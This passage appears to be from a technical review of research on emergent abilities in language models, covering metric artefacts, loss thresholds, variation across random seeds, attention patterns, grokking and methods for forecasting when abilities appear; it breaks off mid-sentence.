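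Some new abilities are predictable from theory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a counterargument to the claim that emergence is an illusion created by the choice of metric. The result is good evidence that larger models can have new abilities, but anyone who knows the minimum can predict which models will fail. An ability that smaller models lack is therefore unpredictable only to someone whose sole evidence is those models' scores.

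### The demand for a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to return to the sense of "emergent" used in physics. They argue that emergence requires at least coarse-graining, which means describing a system with a few variables that predict its behaviour without the finer details. For example, to predict how water flows, an engineer needs its pressure and total mass but not the position of every molecule.

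On this view, a sudden rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a program may start working only when somebody adds its final control loop, and the resulting jump in performance is not emergence.

They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
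- The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state also needs a new description.
- The model makes use of compressed internal representations.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- What it gains from one task helps it to solve different ones.

The standard is harder to meet for systems that learn. In what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex structure, as atoms do in a crystal. Language models fall under "knowledge-in" emergence, because they absorb structure from vast amounts of text and training adjusts every parameter individually. Their complex behaviour may simply reflect complex training data. Test scores can't show whether it does, so researchers have to examine the network's internal workings.

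One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being shown one. Scale played no part in this finding. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" rather than a compact model, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and report that most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

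Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it can't adapt its methods to new kinds of problem. They take intelligence to mean solving many problems with a few simple concepts, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. They believe language models have shown emergent capability at best.

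Krakauer and colleagues argue, in part, that a person can grasp a task within minutes from a spoken instruction, and that this reorganises brain activity in a way that takes monkeys long training. They say nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. The contrast may be less clear than they suggest, because Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, describe models that read one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", and then correctly interpreted new uses of it. However, this is evidence about behaviour, and Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence of an internal change.

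### Is it all in-context learning?

A simpler explanation is that many abilities that seem separate are all in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can answer 12 by adding the two numbers and then adding one.

Lu and colleagues made this argument in 2024. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. Those two were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

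Instruction-tuned models can do many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict the argument, but according to Bonial and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Lu's study, these tasks overlap heavily with the ones that models solve from examples. They suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use a description of the task as it would use examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with their base models and concludes that scale makes models better at drawing on their pretraining data rather than giving them emergent abilities.

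The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if some tasks are easier than others, two different mechanisms would tend to succeed on the same ones. The explanation is also incomplete. In Lu and colleagues' account, in-context learning improves with scale until it is good enough for a particular task. That would reduce a long list of new abilities to one, but larger models would still do things that smaller ones can't, and we would still need to explain the threshold for each task.

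Berti and colleagues object that the models in the study are out of date, and cite newer results such as OpenAI's o3 scoring 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. This doesn't answer the argument. Developers train models like o3 extensively after pretraining, so their scores can't show what a base model would do without examples.

Bonial and colleagues extend the argument to all language models except those that use tools or act as agents. They claim that models extrapolate from their training data, and that the prompt determines which parts of the data they draw on. As evidence, they cite a finding that models are worse at continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens when those tokens are rarer in the pretraining text. They also cite the drop in accuracy on base-9 arithmetic and a test of spotting social blunders in short stories. The best model scored 0.4 on the social blunders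 test, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. These last two tests date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current models.

They say their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply what it knows on a test that ruled out help from its training data. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on scrambled competition problems, which is some evidence that a model can do this, but the result doesn't rule out help from the training data.

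### Emergence during training

When an ability appears depends on more than a model's size. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

Abilities also appear within a single training run, as the loss falls. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tested saved checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. It compared accuracy with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss on held-out text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

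Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes had similar average accuracy when their perplexity was the same. On six tasks where accuracy jumped between one finished model and the next, it rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. But during training, accuracy on these tasks fluctuated around a fairly smooth upward trend, so some of the apparent suddenness came from comparing only a handful of finished models.

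*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), however, reports real thresholds. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. On four of these, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Making a model larger is only one way to lower its loss.

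Loss is also an imperfect measure. It can be compared only between models that split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text. Berti and colleagues also describe two models that had the same perplexity but very different capabilities after a distribution shift.

### Why an emergent ability may not be robust

O'Brien and colleagues expected any truly emergent capability to persist when the prompt changed, and planned a separate test for this. Wei and colleagues' definition does not require it. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but the four- and five-digit versions only at 175 billion. The smaller model's emergent ability largely failed when the numbers grew by one digit, although the method of carrying is the same.

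*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives a cleaner example from small networks trained to count from one number to another. All the single-layer networks were almost perfect on sequences of 30 numbers, a length within their training range, but failed on sequences of 60. Some deeper networks could handle the longer sequences. A test with only familiar lengths would not have revealed this difference.

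Another of its experiments trains networks to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by using the sentence's structure to find the main auxiliary and moving that. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the second correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Networks that learn either rule score about 100% on sentences like those in training. On sentences that distinguish the rules, networks that move the first auxiliary score about 0%, while those that use the structure still score about 100%.

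## Whether the jump comes from the metric

How sudden a rise looks also depends on the scoring rule. When GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%, an answer with one wrong digit scored zero, so the score could not show how close the smaller model had come. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that models improve smoothly and that such scoring makes the improvement look sudden in many of the cases Wei and colleagues had catalogued.

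### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for example as a power law with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exact form doesn't matter as long as the curve is smooth. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of a token's probability, the chance of getting one token right also rises smoothly:

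$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and the metric is exact match, so one wrong token makes the score zero. If each token is right independently of the others, the expected score is about $p(N)^L$. For a ten-token answer, this gives the following scores.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
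|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 3 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. The average number of wrong tokens falls by two each time. Token edit distance, the number of corrections the output needs, behaves much like this average and is roughly $L(1-p)$.

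Multiple-choice scoring distorts progress differently, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one, and then gets full credit. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score avoids this jump by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

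### The independence assumption

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens are not really independent and treat $p^L$ as an approximation, but it can be a poor one. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers. Its exact-match score is 35% if its mistakes are independent, 90% if one answer in ten is entirely wrong and the rest are entirely right, and zero if every answer contains exactly one wrong token. In addition problems, mistakes can cluster in a few answers or be spread across many, because a missed carry can spoil several digits in one sum, and a model that never carries will often get just one digit wrong.

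The argument holds even if token errors are not independent. Let $p_i$ be the probability of getting token $i$ right given that all the earlier tokens are right. If a model samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, the product of the $p_i$ is exactly its chance of answering a given problem perfectly. This product can stay near zero and then climb steeply even if every $p_i$ rises smoothly.

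The argument holds only if the loss falls smoothly on the task in question, and a smooth training loss doesn't guarantee this. If sums made up 0.1% of the training tokens and the loss on them suddenly fell from 3 to 1, the overall loss would fall by only 0.002. In slides on the *Mirage* paper, the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) raises the related doubt that many of the capabilities people care about may not depend smoothly on per-token probabilities at all.

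### Three tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, the models had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was steady. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

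Since the outputs were the same, only the metric can explain the difference between the two curves. But four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. A model could also improve its edit distance by learning to estimate the first digit, without learning to add. For example, the sum of 4,812 and 3,951 is 8,763, so a model that answers 8,000 has one digit right.

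Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo surveyed BIG-bench, reasoning that if sudden rises came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the breakthroughness measure $B$, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. When the researchers switched to the Brier score for tasks on which the LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared.

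The count of metrics is weaker evidence than the rescoring because it doesn't adjust for how often BIG-bench uses each metric. A metric used on hundreds of tasks has more chances to show a jump than one used on three. The researchers also warn that some jumps may be flukes because there are so many results. They estimate about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, but their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

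In their last test, the researchers tried to create jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of sudden new abilities. A small network for reading handwritten digits improved smoothly on single digits as they made it larger. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, the improvement looked abrupt. A network that reads 70% of digits correctly will get ten out of ten only about 3% of the time. They produced a similar effect in networks that compress and rebuild photographs by counting only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

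This proves that a harsh metric can turn smooth progress into a jump, as ARC-AGI-3's squared score also can, but not that the published jumps in language models arose this way, so the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results matter more.

### How small tests hide low success rates

Exact match also makes small models look less able than they are, because they may have no successes on a short test. A model with a 0.1% success rate will fail every problem on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 problems for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, even under exact match.

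*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a method called PassUntil for measuring such low rates. The tester keeps sampling answers to a problem until a set number are right, usually one or two, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. Two successes in 4,000 attempts would suggest a rate of about 0.05%. An estimate from so few successes is rough, so a tester would need to combine results from many problems.

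The method is designed for tasks on which guessing never works, so it excludes multiple choice. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that has learned a little might score 26%. A test needs about 7,500 questions for that difference to reach two standard errors.

### Exact success and forecasts

Partial credit may be the wrong thing to measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, sees little use in rewarding 37 for being closer than −2.591. Edit distance would not even reward numerical closeness, since 37 and 98 each have one wrong digit. For tasks like this, exact match measures what the user cares about, even if scores rise sharply with scale.

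A smoother metric would still be valuable if researchers could use it to forecast the exact-match score. Wei agreed in his reply, written the year after the 2022 paper, but he knew of no substantial evidence that they could. He and his colleagues had already found that loss on the right answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

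Exact match magnifies errors in a forecast of per-token accuracy. If a model is expected to get 95% of tokens right but gets 90%, the predicted score on ten-token answers is 60% and the actual score is 35%. On 100-token answers, a model that gets 99% of tokens right scores 37%, while one that gets 98% right scores 13%. So a smooth curve through the scores of finished models doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the last point from the earlier ones.

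Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also argue that curves look abrupt partly because there are few large models. Wei accepts that the curve might look smooth if developers trained models of every size in between, but he argues that even then nobody could extrapolate the later rise from the flat part.

Later work gives him some support. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 include some on which larger models did worse, some with noisy results and some with no trend, so they are not all cases of sudden emergence. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes task performance as hard to extrapolate, even with carefully constructed metrics.

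### The effect of wrong options

A later study by some of the critics weakened the claim that continuous metrics restore predictability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It traced the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into an accuracy score.

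The calculation starts with $p_{\text{right}}$, the probability that the model gives the right answer out of everything it could write. The tester then compares this with the probabilities of the wrong options, by computing the right answer's share of the total:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}} + \sum_j p_{\text{wrong},j}}.$$

The model gets the question right if no wrong option has a larger share of the probability than the right answer. Accuracy therefore depends on how the wrong options divide the rest. In the following invented example, the larger model gives the right answer three times as much probability as the smaller one but gets the question wrong.

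| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Share of right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger | 6% | 8%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 40% | Wrong |

For each question, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how strongly the score correlated with training computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. It was that high for only about 40% of questions when the score was the right option's share of the probability assigned to all the options. Switching from this share to the Brier score made little difference, while switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

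The sharpest drop on that benchmark therefore came from a continuous step in the calculation, before any threshold was applied. This bears on the original dispute because the Brier score was one of the smooth alternatives the 2023 paper recommended. It removes the threshold from multiple-choice scoring but still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is about as probable as the right answer, so the effects need not cancel out. The researchers found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as computation increases, but by amounts that vary by orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately on each question, but leave open whether this can work.

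However, a correlation with computation does not test whether scores can be forecast, and some of these models performed too poorly for their scores to show a clear trend. The largest model in the Pythia family does no better than guessing on MMLU.

### Rises that remain under continuous metrics

If wrong options matter this much, a rising probability for the right answer may not mean the model is getting better at the task. Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses this point to defend emergence. Xia and colleagues had found that perplexity on the right options fell smoothly on almost all their BIG-bench tasks. But perplexity on the wrong options fell too, and the two began to diverge only late in training. Du and colleagues argue that the model gains the ability when it starts to tell right options from wrong ones.

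Their own evidence comes from more than 30 models that they trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese benchmarks, scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below a threshold of about 2.2, whatever the model's size. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, they also used two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both improved beyond chance only after the loss fell below the same threshold.

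The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this can happen without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.75 because it is less overconfident, even though it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress on the task.

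*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* applies the same reasoning to the LaMDA results in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. It argues that on the four tasks, only the largest model scored better than it would have by giving every option equal probability, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models was not improvement at the task. This argument depends on the assumption that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each Brier score by the number of options, which was inferred from a score that would otherwise be implausibly low. The paper concludes that a continuous metric still needs a baseline suited to the task.

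Du and colleagues describe performance, measured from chance level, as a function of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with a threshold $\eta$:

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(\mathcal{L}) & \text{if } \mathcal{L} < \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular model size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with size roughly as $\mathcal{L}_\infty + (N_0/N)^a$, where $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. A model crosses the threshold when

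$$N > N_0\,(\eta - \mathcal{L}_\infty)^{-1/a}.$$

If $\eta$ is 2.2, $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is 1.7 and $a$ is 0.3, the required size is about ten times $N_0$. But no particular size is necessary. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered data.

The threshold results are good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval. They are weaker evidence for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues used only exact match there, and exact match hides early progress on tasks that take several steps of reasoning. The results contradict the claim that small models were steadily improving at the exam questions, but they don't show a sudden leap in ability, because the curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually.

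Other evidence for thresholds comes from small models. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. In one setting, models of every size acquired an ability at a loss of about 0.065, although the larger models reached that loss after fewer training examples. In another, the smallest model acquired it at a somewhat higher loss than the rest. These results broadly support Du and colleagues, but the task was artificial.

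*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. These statistics are continuous, so a pass mark could not have caused the jump. But they describe the structure of language rather than success at a task, so they don't show that an ability appeared.

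On some tasks, even the loss curve bends sharply as models grow. Wei's example is the loss on correct answers when models write text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Networks that differ only in their random seed can also split into successful and unsuccessful groups under a continuous metric. Neither result fits the premise that underlying performance improves smoothly on every task.

An average can also stay flat because performance improves on some questions and declines on others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions from six datasets by difficulty and measured performance with a version of the Brier score, a continuous metric. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it got better. On the easiest questions, it improved, declined and then improved steadily. These opposing trends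 can partly cancel until both groups improve, and then the average rises. The continuous metric reveals changes that accuracy hides, but they are not the steady progress that the 2023 argument is based on.

### Sharpness and novelty

The *Mirage* paper establishes that a steep curve under exact match or multiple-choice scoring is not enough to show a steep change in the model. Showing such a change also requires rescoring the outputs with a continuous metric, comparing the result with guessing, and using enough problems to detect rare successes. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that large models can't have emergent abilities.

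Whether an ability is new is a separate question from whether the metric produces the jump. A model that gets 3% of ten-digit sums right is useless as a calculator, while one that gets 90% right might be useful to someone who checks its answers. That difference in usefulness is real even if per-token accuracy rose smoothly. However, the small GPT-3 models scored above chance, which is evidence that they had some arithmetic ability.

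We can't tell from those scores how the small models got their right answers. A model might use the correct procedure for carrying but make frequent mistakes, or it might remember some common sums and estimate the rest. Both could produce the same success rate and average edit distance, but only the first would have a weak form of the larger model's ability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in their internal mechanisms.

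## Why abilities appear suddenly, and whether that can be forecast

Developers usually train only one model of each size because large training runs are expensive. A graph of the models' scores reliably shows how an ability grows with size only if a second run at each size would score about the same. For some abilities, a second run would score differently, so part of the sudden improvement is due to chance.

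### Chance in training

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers on addition, with 200 random seeds at each size, to see how much runs differ. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. The networks wrote each answer backwards, starting from the units, and the problems included hints marking each digit's position. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their seed fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy.

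Such clusters can produce a sudden jump. As a simplified example, suppose every successful run scores 90%, every failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 95% | about 86% | 90% |

The mean rises with each increase in model size, but a typical single run jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one model per size may see the jump between a different pair of sizes, and has a 25% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one.

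The addition results resembled this example. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose more smoothly in most cases. In a related task, counting from one number to another, widening the networks initially lowered mean accuracy. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded.

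One change was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. The smallest networks never managed the longer sums, but a cluster of highly successful runs appeared as soon as the networks were wide enough or had about three layers. The researchers interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. A study with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high. If the chance of success just above the minimum is 10%, a single run fails 90% of the time, and ten runs all fail 35% of the time.

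Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous measure. For each test sum $x$ in the set $X$, they took the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, and then averaged over all the sums:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i L_i(x).$$

They used the loss on the worst token because mistakes are rare and an average would hide them. If one token out of 41 has a loss of 4 and the rest have almost none, the average is only 0.1. The runs still formed two clusters under this measure, so the pass mark did not cause the split.

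The sudden ability in this experiment is an OOD result, since no training sum had more than 35 digits. The researchers trained every network until it had converged on sums of familiar lengths, so an ordinary held-out test would probably not have shown the difference between the clusters. An OOD score from one run is also weak evidence about a training method or a model size, because with another seed the network might have ended up in the other cluster.

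Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers simulated fresh runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions, using 80 separately randomised copies for each proportion of MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, but the distribution of the copies' training loss had a single smooth peak.

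This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment provides. The two groups differ mostly in whether a copy has relearned the answer format, and the copies shared nearly all their pretrained parameters, so models trained from scratch might vary differently. With 10% MMLU questions, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or higher, but it made five passes through the data while the smaller model made two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

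### Attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with 154 saved checkpoints per training run, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to supply the missing token.

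All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied with the seed. The team dated the ability from the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's most probable one. That criterion is pass-or-fail, but the probability of the right token, which is continuous, also stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the rise could have been gradual within that interval, but it was fast compared with the whole run.

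The jump coincided with a change in attention. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to that token and the earlier ones, and passes on information from them in proportion to the weights. In the copying task, two heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. One then learned to attend to the previous token, and the other to the text that the model had to copy.

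To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded each head's attention weights. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replacing one head's weights at a time with the recorded ones, and identified the 16 heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing all 16 together in the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the jump. The method also worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

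The result is good evidence that the attention patterns were the last part the models needed to learn in these cases. It doesn't show that they were the only part that took long to learn, because the models may have learned other slow parts before the earlier checkpoint. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which makes a strong recovery more likely. When they compared different copying prompts in the largest model, the heads common to two prompts' top 16 made up 23% of all the heads in either set, against 5% for heads picked at random. So the mechanism was partly shared and partly specific to the prompt. All these tasks are simple, and the models are tiny by current standards.

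An artificial task helps explain why a pattern might appear suddenly. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that attends to only two of the right three bits does no better than guessing, because the third flips the answer half the time. Training therefore does little to reinforce a pattern that is nearly right. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell in steps. In one step, two attention heads jointly learned the pattern for a single output bit.

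Baherwani and colleagues then pushed every head's attention towards the correct bits, and the networks learned almost at once. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, a network learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. Networks with more heads also learned better. The team suggests that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a larger model has more chances to find it. This fits the finding that larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably, although nobody has tested this explanation in those models.

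If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its overall training loss can still fall smoothly.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Researchers studied it in small networks before most of the work on seeds and attention patterns. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes the original experiment, by Power and colleagues, which used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when there are 12 numbers. The networks first reduced their training loss almost to zero while doing no better than chance on sums held out of training. After many more passes through the training data, they suddenly solved the held-out sums perfectly. The delay depended partly on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters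 small.

The held-out sums come from the same source as the training sums, so grokking concerns ordinary generalisation, not OOD generalisation. It also differs from the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues studied, which appear in the training loss itself. Grokking happens when the training loss can barely fall any further, so monitoring that loss alone would give no warning of it.

One explanation is that the network contains two competing circuits, or groups of parts that work together. One memorises answers and the other carries out a general method, and the network's behaviour changes when the general circuit becomes more efficient. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reviews work on hidden progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change while its accuracy on new examples is still flat. In that work, the general circuit formed gradually, and accuracy jumped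 once the circuit passed a threshold.

Developers could in principle use a progress measure to predict that an ability will soon appear. But they would need to know which circuit to look for, which is much easier for modular arithmetic than for an ability no model has yet shown.

### What a forecast would have to predict

Variation between seeds limits how precise any forecast can be. At the third size in the earlier example, the mean score is 56%, but no run gets that score. The best possible forecast is a 60% chance of scoring 90% and a 40% chance of scoring 5%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore recommends predicting the probability of success separately from the score of a successful run. Most existing methods predict a single score or threshold.

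### Measuring very low success rates

PassUntil, the method that keeps sampling answers until one or two are right, can detect improvement in models that score zero on an ordinary test. To turn this into a forecast, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* assumes that the success rate depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}).$$

This follows from the power law for token loss if the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate. The tester estimates $c$ and $\alpha$ from small models, then substitutes a larger $N$. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters succeeds 1% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula gives 10% at 10 billion parameters and 31% at 100 billion. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, it gives 16% and 48%, so a small error in $\alpha$ matters more when the forecast is for a larger model.

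The researchers trained two series of models on different data and sampled up to 100,000 answers per problem. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. They made one set of forecasts by fitting the curve to the average over all problems. For the other set, they fitted a curve to each problem and also used the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest ones.

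| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis), second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the first row and is the smallest of the four. On Emoji Movie, the same procedure's prediction was 19% too high, and the simpler fit did better. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short distance. The largest model has 1.6 times the parameters of the next one and took about 2.6 times the computation, since the amount of training data grew with the model. Even that model solved only 6% of the programming problems, so the test covers only the very start of the rise.

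Some abilities didn't follow the formula. Of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, five had success rates that rose at an accelerating pace, which the formula can't produce. The other three had gaps in their data because the smallest models produced no right answer within the sampling limit. The researchers propose that a model has more than one circuit for the task, and that the circuit that works best in small models improves slowly and another overtakes it in larger ones. Having several steps wouldn't by itself explain the acceleration, because the researchers prove that if each step follows the formula, the overall success rate bends the other way.

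A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better, but it has four adjustable constants, and the researchers fitted it only after seeing the data. If they are right, success rates in small models may reflect a circuit that the large model no longer relies on, and measuring the small models more precisely would not solve this problem.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when a model will first do better than chance on a task, using only models that are still at chance. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data lowers this threshold further. By measuring how the threshold changes as the amount of data shrinks, they could estimate where it would be with only the few examples in a prompt.

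They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and rising in a straight line after that:

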